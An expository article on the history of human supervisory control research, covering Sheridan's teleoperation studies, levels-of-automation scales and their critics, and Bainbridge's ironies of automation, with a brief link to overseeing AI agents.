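# Human supervisory control research and the oversight of AI agents

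## What supervisory control is and how it began

In supervisory control, a person directs and intermittently adjusts a computer that controls a physical process. The computer measures the state of the process through sensors and changes it through actuators, such as motors and valves. The person sets the goals, watches the results and steps in when the computer cannot handle a situation. Examples include a pilot who enters an altitude into an autopilot and a control-room operator who sets the temperature for an automatic controller to maintain. Engineers and psychologists have studied supervisory control since the 1960s, largely because it requires people to spend less time steering and more time monitoring, and it is not obvious that they do this well.

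The early research concerned mechanical arms in places people could not easily reach. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere knew about the remote control of underwater vehicles. (A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and actuators that a person operates from a distance.) Later writers mostly cite the report for its ten-level scale of automation, but its definition of supervisory control is still useful. It describes a hierarchy with a device at the bottom that has sensors, actuators and a computer, and can make decisions and control itself for short periods under restricted conditions. Above it is a person who monitors the device remotely and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

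The definition excludes manual control, in which the person controls the machine continuously. In *Superman*, a 1979 report on an experimental manipulator of that name, Brooks and Sheridan explain the difference in terms of signals. Under manual control, the operator's hand movements go directly to the remote arm, and the sensor readings come directly back. Under supervisory control, the signals pass through two computers, one beside the operator and one beside the arm. The arm's computer usually receives a coded instruction that stands for many movements, and it sends back a selection of the sensor data. The operator can also share a task with the computer, so that both work on it at once, or trade it, so that one hands it over entirely to the other.

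Full automation also falls outside the definition, because no person remains to take the task back, but this boundary is less sharp. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, conceded that an independent robot and a supervised machine need much the same kind of intelligence; the difference is whether the designer relies on the machine to handle every contingency or expects a person to help. The case for keeping the person was that the work was unpredictable. In a passage that Brooks and Sheridan quote, Sheridan reasoned that engineers automate what they understand, and "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand".

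### The problem of delay

In the 1940s, Raymond Goertz and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory built "master-slave" manipulators for handling radioactive material. The operator moved a master arm, a slave arm behind the shielding copied the motion, and any resistance the slave arm met pushed back on the operator's hand. This works well over short distances, but over long ones the signal takes so long to travel that the operator sees and feels the results of a movement only after making the next.

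Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested what people do about this by inserting a delay between the master and the slave. Most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a short movement, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made another. The method is accurate but slow, and Ferrell could predict how slow from measurements taken with no delay at all. In simplified form,

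T ≈ T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits and d is the delay for a signal to go out and come back. A task with 20 waits therefore costs an extra 52 seconds on the Moon, where Ferrell and Sheridan put the average loop delay at 2.6 seconds. For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds, which would add more than an hour. Even that is too low: 188 seconds is about how long a radio signal needs to travel one way at the planet's closest approach, so the true loop delay is roughly double.

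Continuous steering does not solve the problem of delay. If the force on the remote arm is continuously fed back to the operator's hand, it arrives late, and the hand's response disturbs a movement that has already changed. In a later review of research needs for space, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan wrote that both theory and experiment had shown that such delayed feedback makes the system unstable.

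Since nobody can shorten d, the remaining option is to reduce N by having the machine do more between human commands. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed to do this with three control loops. The remote loop connects the arm, its sensors and a computer at the distant site, and works toward a short-range goal such as closing the jaws on an object. The delay does not affect this loop because its signals travel only a short distance. In the supervisory loop, the operator sets those goals one after another, adjusts the machine's settings and, if necessary, guides the arm directly. The local loop connects the operator to a nearby computer that simulates the remote arm, so the operator can try out a command and see a predicted result at once.

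The person does more in this scheme than give permission. Ferrell and Sheridan worked through a small planning problem in which a pair of jaws must move block A to a new position while block B is in the way. With ten positions along each of two directions for the jaws and for both blocks, and with jaws that are either open or closed, a computer that searches for the cheapest route has to consider

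(2 × 10 × 10) × (10 × 10) × (10 × 10) = 2,000,000 states.

If the operator first says "move B aside" and then "move A", the computer has two searches of 20,000 states each. That particular search is now trivial for computers, but the division of labour it illustrates, in which a person splits a large task into pieces that a machine can complete, is still relevant.

McCandlish (1967) provided some early experimental support in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, which simulated an arm moving a block from one hole to another under delayed and intermittent feedback. Operators tried to use as few commands as possible, and after many hours of practice they could call on subroutines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. According to Ferrell and Sheridan, the subroutines eventually reduced the number of commands, but at first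 operators performed worse on the part of the task they still did by hand, apparently because they used the help to make the work easier rather than to improve their score. When a subroutine had bugs, operators often called up the display, which was off during automatic operation, to reassure themselves that the system was still working.

Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, compared degrees of computer assistance on a different system and found that the most highly programmed form had an advantage both with a three-second delay and with no delay. The original argument for supervisory control depended on delay, so it can't explain the advantage without one. Sheridan explained that advantage by reaction time, since a computer next to the arm can stop a collision or tighten a slipping grip sooner than a distant person can.

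### The supervisor's five functions

When a computer runs the fast loop, the person's job resembles management. Sheridan divided that job into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Planning means deciding what the machine should do, under what constraints, and what to do if it fails. Teaching means putting the plan into a form the computer can execute, by typing commands or demonstrating a movement. Monitoring means watching the display and judging whether what it shows is normal. Intervening means stopping the machine, correcting it or taking over by hand. Learning means applying experience from one run to the next.

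The list of supervisory functions was never quite fixed. Brooks and Sheridan, who based their analogy on a human boss and a subordinate, ended their list with correcting and trusting. In *Automation*, a short statement on the future of the field, Sheridan counted six functions by separating diagnosing a problem from intervening. The separation matters because a person can notice that something is wrong, and have a working stop button, and still not know what to do.

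The functions form nested loops. Monitoring leads back to itself, since a supervisor who sees nothing unusual on the display looks again. Intervening usually leads back to teaching, since a machine that has stopped needs a new instruction before it can continue. Learning leads back to planning, perhaps only when the same job comes up again. Most of the supervisor's time goes into monitoring, the innermost loop. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter that compares the computer to a talented assistant, attributes this to the operator's need to estimate the state of the system before deciding whether the assistant needs help.

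### An example: taking a nut off a bolt

When an operator uses SUPERMAN, the MIT manipulator, to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, the task involves all five functions.

In the planning stage, the operator splits the job into two programs. The nut may be anywhere and at any angle, so the first program has to work relative to wherever the hand is when it starts. The box is always in the same place, so the second program can use fixed positions.

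*Teaching.* The operator switches the computer to its DEFINE state and enters commands through dedicated buttons. Some commands take a number. Others record a position, which the operator supplies by moving the arm there and pressing the button. The program for the nut has fourteen lines:

| Lines | Command | Effect when the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | Shifts all recorded positions to match the hand's position at the start |
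| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the point to which the loop returns |
| 3–4 | Recorded position, GRASP | Places the hand on the nut and grips it with a set force |
| 5 | Recorded position | Turns the hand by 180 degrees |
| 6 | INCREMENT | Pulls a short way in the direction that would free the nut |
| 7 | IF FORCE GREATER THAN 100 | Tests whether the nut resists the pull |
| 8 | GO TO 2 | If it resists, the nut is still on the bolt |
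| 9 | GO TO 3 | If it does not, the nut is free |
| 10–13 | LABEL 2, INCREMENT back, OPEN, GO TO 1 | Undoes the pull, releases the nut and starts another turn |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | Ends the program |

The force test in line 7 makes this supervisory control rather than a recording. The operator does not know how many turns the nut needs and does not have to count them, because the computer closes the control loop through its own sensor. A second, shorter program moves the hand over the edge of the box to its centre and opens the jaws. The operator saves the two programs together as a single task file and can then run the whole job with one button.

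*Monitoring.* In the EXECUTE state the computer moves the arm and the operator watches.

*Intervening.* If the hand slips, for example, the operator can press STOP, which freezes the arm until a further signal, or simply pull on the master arm. Pulling puts the computer into a state called TAKEOVER. The slave arm moved while the program ran, but the master arm stayed where the operator had left it, so their positions no longer match. The operator has to clear this mismatch before choosing whether to return to STANDBY or let the program continue.

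To learn, the operator can run a new string of commands immediately as a trial. If the grip is too weak, the operator edits the command that sets it, tries again, and saves the working version for the next nut.

Brooks and Sheridan timed operators on this task and on five others: fetching a tool, returning it, taking samples, turning a valve and digging. They concluded that, even with no delay and a clear view, supervisory control could improve performance over every form of manual control except the master-slave arm with force feedback, the close descendant of Goertz's design. This evidence comes from a laboratory, where plastic beads stood in for the seabed, and from people testing a system they had built. The exception makes the evidence more believable, but it also limits the conclusion, because a computer in the middle may add little where a person has a direct and responsive connection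 to the work.

### From manipulators to control rooms

Industry had meanwhile reached a similar arrangement in a different way. Process plants already used electronic controllers, each of which kept one quantity, such as a flow or a temperature, at a chosen value called the set point. The plant computers of the early 1970s had little memory and few outputs, but they could change those set points. Nimmo (2007) calls this supervisory control in *What is a supervisory system?*. "Supervisory" has a slightly different meaning here because the computer supervises the controllers. The operator supervises the computer and is therefore three levels above the valve.

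*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history covering 1940 to 1985, describes the development in six stages, from a person doing the task by hand to one person supervising several processes, each with its own computer. By the early 1980s, supervisory control covered much more than robot arms. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, listed conventional and nuclear power plants, propulsion systems, modern aircraft and military command systems. It also allowed a broader definition, which requires only that a computer do complex processing between the operator and the system, even if the computer does not close a control loop of its own.

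The council had already devoted one of the six chapters in its 1983 report, *Research Needs for Human Factors*, to the subject. That chapter noted that these jobs, unlike removing a nut with SUPERMAN, combine great responsibility with little to do. A reactor operator or a pilot on a long flight may spend most of a shift monitoring and rarely need to intervene. The workshop's participants did not claim to know how to design for this. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that researchers knew little about the strategies supervisors use or how errors arise between person and computer, and that government and industry were adopting the technology regardless.

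Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented supervisory control to artificial intelligence researchers in *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The idea is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or using websites. A person who gives an agent a goal, leaves the individual steps to it, and checks or stops it along the way is in much the same position as Sheridan's operator, although the agent works in a code repository or a web browser more often than it moves a mechanical arm.

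## The 1978 levels-of-automation scale, its revisions and its critics

A designer of a supervisory control system has to decide how much of the work to leave to the computer, from none to all of it. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Engineers have since borrowed the format for factories and cars, and some proposals for grading AI agents follow it too. Critics have argued for more than twenty years that a level number is a poor guide to how well a person and a machine will work together.

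### The ten levels

Most later authors quote a condensed version of the scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed 22 years after the original. The two versions, in shortened wording, are:

| Level | 1978 table | Condensed list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, then turns it over to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
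| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
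| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer starts it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer reports only if the person asks |
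| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report | The computer determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The 1978 table and the condensed list nearly agree from level 5 to level 9, but they differ at the lower levels. Level 1 of the 1978 table still includes a computer, a detail that *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) keeps in its account of the scale. A person using an underwater manipulator can plan every movement and still need a machine to make it. Someone tightening a bolt with a wrench is at level 1 of the condensed list, but the 1978 table has no level for this case. A system that lists the options and recommends one is at level 3 in the 1978 table, while the condensed list puts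 a single recommendation at level 4.

Both versions are cited under the same two names. PetroWiki, a technical wiki for the petroleum industry, and Designing Buildings, a wiki for the construction industry, begin with wording close to the 1978 version. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes eleven levels, numbered 0 to 9 plus a hypothetical level 10, which matches neither version. A reader who sees a system described as "at level 4" therefore needs to know which list the author used.

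The condensed list also omits most of the original table and mostly describes the computer's side. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a table three pages long, with one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's. The table built each level from a few elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party what happened. At level 1, the person gets the options, selects one and starts the action. At higher levels, arrows between the columns show where one party has to wait for the other. In the paper's example, adapted from level 6, the computer gets the options after the person requests them and starts the action after the person approves it.

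The original title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but most people who later used the scale ignored this limit. A job contains many such steps, which can be at different levels. In SUPERMAN's nut-removal task, the operator alone decides where the hand should grip, while the computer determines, without input from the operator, whether the nut has come free. The first decision is near the bottom of the scale and the second is near the top, so no single level is correct for the whole job.

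### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by asking which kind of work the machine takes over. They distinguished four stages:

- information acquisition: sensing and collecting data
- information analysis: combining the data, for example to predict what will happen next
- decision and action selection: choosing what to do
- action implementation: doing it

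A designer can automate each of the four stages to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's ten-level list covers only one stage, and MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* gives the list's title as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". The list's steps, such as offering options or allowing a veto, make little sense for a sensor. Later papers such as *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) nevertheless apply the ten levels to all four stages. In manufacturing, *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* (Frohm and colleagues, 2008) instead uses one seven-step scale for physical work and another for cognitive work.

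Two systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground show that a single number cannot fully describe a system's automation. A ground-proximity warning system alerts the pilot to the danger. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force uses in fighters, takes over the controls if the pilot does not react.

| Stage | Ground-proximity warning | Automatic collision avoidance |
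|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: instruments measure height and motion | High: instruments measure height and motion |
| Information analysis | High: a computer determines that the aircraft is in danger | High: a computer determines that a crash is imminent |
| Decision and action selection | Low: the pilot decides whether to follow the warning | High: the computer starts a recovery if the pilot has not |
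| Action implementation | Low: the pilot flies the recovery | High: the computer flies the recovery |

The systems are much alike in the first two stages, and the pilot depends on the instruments and the calculation in both. If the computer wrongly calculates that the aircraft is clear of the ground, neither system helps. A person who graded only the decision would call the warning system lightly automated and miss that dependence.

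The second system is hard to place even within the decision stage. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* puts it at level 7 because the system acts and then informs the pilot. But the pilot has a short time to act first, which is closer to level 6. The level also doesn't show how long the system is in control. It takes control for only a few seconds, if at all, and the pilot may fly the rest of the mission by hand.

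Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing a level. The designer first picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to come next), complacency and manual skill. The designer adjusts the levels based on these primary criteria, then adjusts them again based on secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

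The procedure rules out the common habit of automating whatever saves money and leaving the rest to the operator. According to a passage from the paper quoted on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013), improving each subsystem separately does not typically produce the best overall system.

A made-up example shows why effects on the operator come first. Suppose that

expected harm per use = (1 − r) × m × c

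where r is the reliability of the automation, m is the share of its errors that the operator fails to catch and c is the cost of an uncaught error. With r = 0.98 and m = 0.1, the expected harm is 0.002c. A better machine with r = 0.99 makes half as many errors. If the operator of the better machine checks it less and m rises to 0.3, the expected harm is 0.003c, which is half as much again. A designer who looked only at reliability would choose the wrong system.

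In collision avoidance, a missed recovery usually destroys the aircraft and kills its pilot, and a warning is useless to a pilot who has lost consciousness. This supports a high level of automation in the last two stages. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of experts, reports that the automatic system has been credited with saving several lives but may make pilots more complacent. Designers using the four-stage model have to weigh those effects against each other, but the model includes no measurement of either.

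### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) proposed another ten levels, based on who performs each of four functions in a continuing control task: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The taxonomy was already in print when Kaber and Endsley (1997) recommended it to process engineers in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. They intended it for manufacturing, remote manipulation, air traffic control and piloting.

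In the table, H means the human, C the computer and H/C both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action support | H/C | H | H | H/C |
| 3. Batch processing | H/C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared control | H/C | H/C | H | H/C |
| 5. Decision support | H/C | H/C | H | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | H/C | H/C | H/C | C |
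| 7. Rigid system | H/C | C | H | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | H/C | H/C | C | C |
| 9. Supervisory control | H/C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

The four functions do not exactly match the four stages of the 2000 model. Endsley and Kaber divide decision-making into generating options and selecting one, while Parasuraman and colleagues divide the handling of information into acquisition and analysis. Endsley and Kaber also use "supervisory control" more narrowly. SUPERMAN's builders called its nut-removal program supervisory control, but in Endsley and Kaber's scheme it would count as batch processing, since the operator plans the work and the computer carries it out.

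Four columns with three possible entries each allow 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, of which the taxonomy names ten. Their order is partly a convention. The person regains a share of the implementation between levels 3 and 4. Between levels 6 and 7, the person regains all of the selection but loses any part in generating options, so level 7 is not obviously more automated than level 6. Kaber and Endsley did measure the effects of the levels, testing all ten on thirty students in a simulated control task.

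### The driving levels

The best-known scale outside the research literature is J3016, by the engineering standards body SAE International. SAE first published it in 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. It grades how a driver and an automated driving feature divide the task of driving while the feature is engaged. Under the 2021 edition the division is:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the feature cannot continue | Conditions |
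|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and feature, which controls either steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Feature | Feature | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited |
| 5 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Unlimited |

The driver's role changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver supervises continuously, and at level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must respond when the car requests it.

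A level 4 feature may work only on one fixed route at low speed, while a level 2 feature may work on most motorways. The level describes how duties are divided between the driver and the system, not how safely either performs them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the 2016 edition excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both affect the car's motion. The 2021 edition keeps this exclusion because such systems intervene only briefly. This is a reasonable way to keep the definition tidy, but it means that two cars with the same level can give their drivers quite different amounts of help.

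### Function allocation and interdependence

Level scales belong to an older line of work on function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published lists of what each does better. He listed perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment among people's strengths, and responding quickly and applying force smoothly among those of machines. Sheridan considers the lists obviously out of date, since sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories, and notes that no replacement has won general agreement.

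In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized such lists for assuming that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job and leave the other parts unchanged. They argued that automation creates new work, because someone has to set up the machine, monitor it and coordinate with it, and that people also change how they do the rest of the job.

Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They wrote in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their procedure puts the consequences for the operator first. The objection is stronger against the level number itself. If a new autopilot function gives the crew a page of settings to check before each descent, the number reflects the work the crew no longer does but not the added checking.

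Johnson and colleagues went further and argued that a level does not describe the important fact about a person and a machine working together, which is what each needs from the other. In their example, a machine selects an action and starts it when the person approves. To approve sensibly, the person needs the reasoning behind the choice and some indication of how confident the machine is. The machine needs information about the person's preferences and any constraints on the activity. Some of these dependencies are hard, meaning the action cannot go ahead without them. Others are soft, such as a progress report or a warning about an unexpected event, and Johnson and colleagues suspected that the soft ones distinguish great teams from good ones.

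They also questioned whether the levels have an order. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning about them, the computer may influence the outcome more than the person who selects one, even though getting the options looks like the lesser task. A machine in the middle of the scale can also seem fully autonomous or not autonomous at all, depending on the definition, because it may be able to do every part of the task without help yet do nothing until a person tells it to.

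Kaber and Endsley gave the fullest reply to the critics in separate 2018 articles, which the National Academies summarise. They argue that taxonomies give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function. Taxonomies also offer, in their view, a systematic way to study how automation affects workload, situation awareness and performance. They add that the levels need not be fixed, since a system can move between them while running, and that designers have to decide how to divide the work in any case.

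The committee, which Endsley chaired, overstated its case when it concluded that these four arguments refute the critics. The reply about changing levels answers the complaint that a level is static, and the last argument is hard to deny. But none of the four shows that a level captures what a person needs to know from the machine. A designer could accept them all and still need an analysis like Johnson and colleagues'.

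### Control as a fixed sum

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale makes designers choose a point on a line from human control to computer automation, where more of one means less of the other. He calls the scale "mind-limiting" and admits that he used to repeat the idea in his own writing.

His alternative puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because no one has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle involves low automation and high human control, and a mousetrap has little of either. He most wants to encourage designs that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places.

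For a single decision, control is often a fixed sum. If a designer lets the computer act without approval, the person loses some control. Over a whole operation the sum is not fixed, because the surgeon can keep every decision about where to cut while the robot improves the movement. The four-stage model already describes this arrangement as low automation of decisions and high automation of implementation. Shneiderman acknowledges the stages but maintains that full automation is still the underlying goal.

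The 1978 report does not support that reading. Sheridan and Verplank wrote that they had neither the devices nor the understanding to build fully autonomous undersea robots. They expected improvements in artificial intelligence to replace some human functions and place greater demands on others. The criticism applies better to later writers who treated the ten levels as steps that systems should move up.

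The two axes lack units, so two engineers who disagree about how much control a pilot has over an aircraft will not settle the matter by plotting it. The older scale makes it easier to describe one of Shneiderman's examples, the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control function out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. The upper levels of the 1978 table differ mainly in what the computer reports to the person, which makes this kind of omission easier to see.

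Shneiderman and Johnson disagree on a remedy. Johnson and colleagues want machines to behave more like teammates, whereas Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should be tools that people operate.

### Prediction and use in design

A scale could still be useful despite all these objections if it predicted how people perform. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on this question, with commentaries by other researchers. Kaber reviewed several conceptual criticisms, including, according to the trade site EE World's report on the issue, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He also conceded that the results of individual experiments conflict, and he called for more detailed models and more research in realistic settings.

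Jamieson and Skraaning, who had studied operators in realistic simulators of complex processes for twenty years, doubted that more detail would help. Much of the evidence that levels have predictive value came from a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Only four of these included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning presented the results of those four and added a then-unpublished experiment of their own with licensed nuclear power plant operators.

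The results are rank correlations between the degree of automation and measures such as performance, workload and situation awareness. A value of 1 means the measure rises consistently with automation, −1 means it falls consistently, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. Of the 15 values in the results table, 12 are zero.

This is a serious problem for applying the student results to a control room, but it is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. The method ranks results by whether they differ significantly, so a small study that detects no difference produces a zero. Professional operators are scarce, and studies of them tend to be small. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method. The safest reading is that the levels had not yet shown predictive value in complex work but may have some in simple tasks.

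A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, found that several airlines first defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. They changed their policies after some experience, because pilots select the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system independently. Switching these four features on or off gives 16 combinations, many of which have no natural order. An aircraft with only its autopilot on, for example, is neither more nor less automated than one with only its autothrottle on. The airlines now let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation.

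At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, a software architect who had reviewed the levels with a technical group asked whether anyone present found them useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. The people at one workshop may not represent the field, and PetroWiki, which the same society runs, still calls Sheridan and Verplank's list the most comprehensive. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had described levels of autonomy as attractive but unproductive as the scientific basis for a development roadmap, in a passage that Shneiderman quotes. The board recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels and use a different framework.

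According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defended the levels as handy and said that designers have nothing better. He also cited SAE's adoption of driving levels as evidence that people find levels useful. SAE's adoption does show that a scale can help manufacturers and regulators agree on terms, but not that the terms predict how drivers behave. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a theory can fail even when nobody has a better one, and they suspected that the concepts themselves were at fault.

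Other commentators were less severe. John Lee thought that considering several perspectives might work better than refining the single question of who does what. Evan Byrne expected that more research on human behaviour would strengthen the models. Sheridan had helped create the scale, but EE World quotes him as arguing in his own commentary that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. In his textbook, he similarly answers the complaint that the scale gave designers no guidance by noting that the original paper was never intended to give any. In 2000 he had already remarked that people took the levels "more seriously than were expected".

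### What a taxonomy can establish without data

Some safety consequences follow from the definitions alone. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, so an operator who has fallen asleep prevents the action. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so the same operator allows it. At level 7 and above, the operator is not guaranteed a chance to prevent an action, because the computer reports it only afterwards, if at all. A designer who has not considered these differences may choose the wrong default.

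A taxonomy can also reveal a gap in a plan. An engineer who fills in the four columns of Endsley and Kaber's table will notice if nobody has decided who selects among the options. A taxonomy can help researchers compare experiments too, if they say which version they are using.

But the definitions don't show how often operators fall asleep, whether the person who approves an action at level 5 has read it, or how much time is "plenty" at level 6. These unknowns all affect m, the share of errors the operator misses in the expected-harm example above. Two systems at the same level can have very different values of m if one has a clearer display or a less tired operator, so a designer has to measure m with real operators doing the actual work.

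## Theory: Bainbridge's ironies and models of a supervisor's attention

There are general reasons to expect m, the share of errors an operator misses, to be high in a well-automated system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out most of them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process plant operators, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate partly to avoid the problems of relying on people, and she argued that they may make those problems bigger. Other researchers tried to calculate how often a supervisor should look at a machine and how many machines one supervisor can look after.

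### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and would like to remove him. She replied that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret. She also pointed out that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves him the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support for any of them. Sheridan had given much the same fact as a reason to keep a person in the system, but Bainbridge asked whether that person would still be able to do the job.

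The remaining job has two parts: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails.

Taking over manual control requires practice. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process to a new level, from a 1974 volume edited by Edwards and Lees. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and the output moved smoothly to the target, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around it. She added that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may now be a novice. The studies support the difference between experts and novices, but she cited nothing on how fast an expert's skills decline. Experimenters have since studied this in people who use AI.

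A loss of skill is made worse by its timing, because an operator usually takes over when something is wrong with the process and the job calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal. An unpractised operator also has to correct his own clumsy adjustments, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his last correction.

Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. This was a forecast made without data on those generations. She also observed that operators who ran a plant manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before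 their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly on an automated plant has not had this preparation.

Bainbridge had better evidence on monitoring. She cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. This goes further than the experiments, since an operator whose detection gets worse may still catch some faults, and how much worse it gets has to be measured. Someone also has to notice when the alarm stops working. The traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

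The last step of Bainbridge's argument is purely logical, and it concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. But it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to overrule these decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

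That conclusion holds where the only way to check a decision is to make it again, but there is often an easier way. For example, someone who could not calculate the right settings for a boiler can still see that the pressure is approaching its limit. The difficulty of the monitor's task therefore depends on how hard it is to recognise a bad result, which varies greatly between jobs.

The experiments Bainbridge cited on computer assistance also gave mixed results. In a study by Ephrath, a system performed worse with computer help because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better for a single control loop, but that an autopilot was better in a cockpit simulator, where there was much more to do. Bainbridge inferred that computer help is most useful when workload is high. She claimed that automation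 does not necessarily remove the difficulties, not that it always makes them worse.

### Her remedies

What the operator should do about a failure depends, in Bainbridge's account, on how quickly it develops and whether the process can stop:

| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and respond by hand |
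| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Train the operator to respond almost automatically, and automate whatever there is no time to do by hand |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | Provide a reliable automatic response at whatever cost; if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the process |

Bainbridge recommended alarms to help operators notice failures, and further alarms to monitor those alarms if necessary, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it, so the system should report unusual adjustments as well as unusual results. If the operator has to monitor individual decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that a person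 can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. She rejected the popular idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

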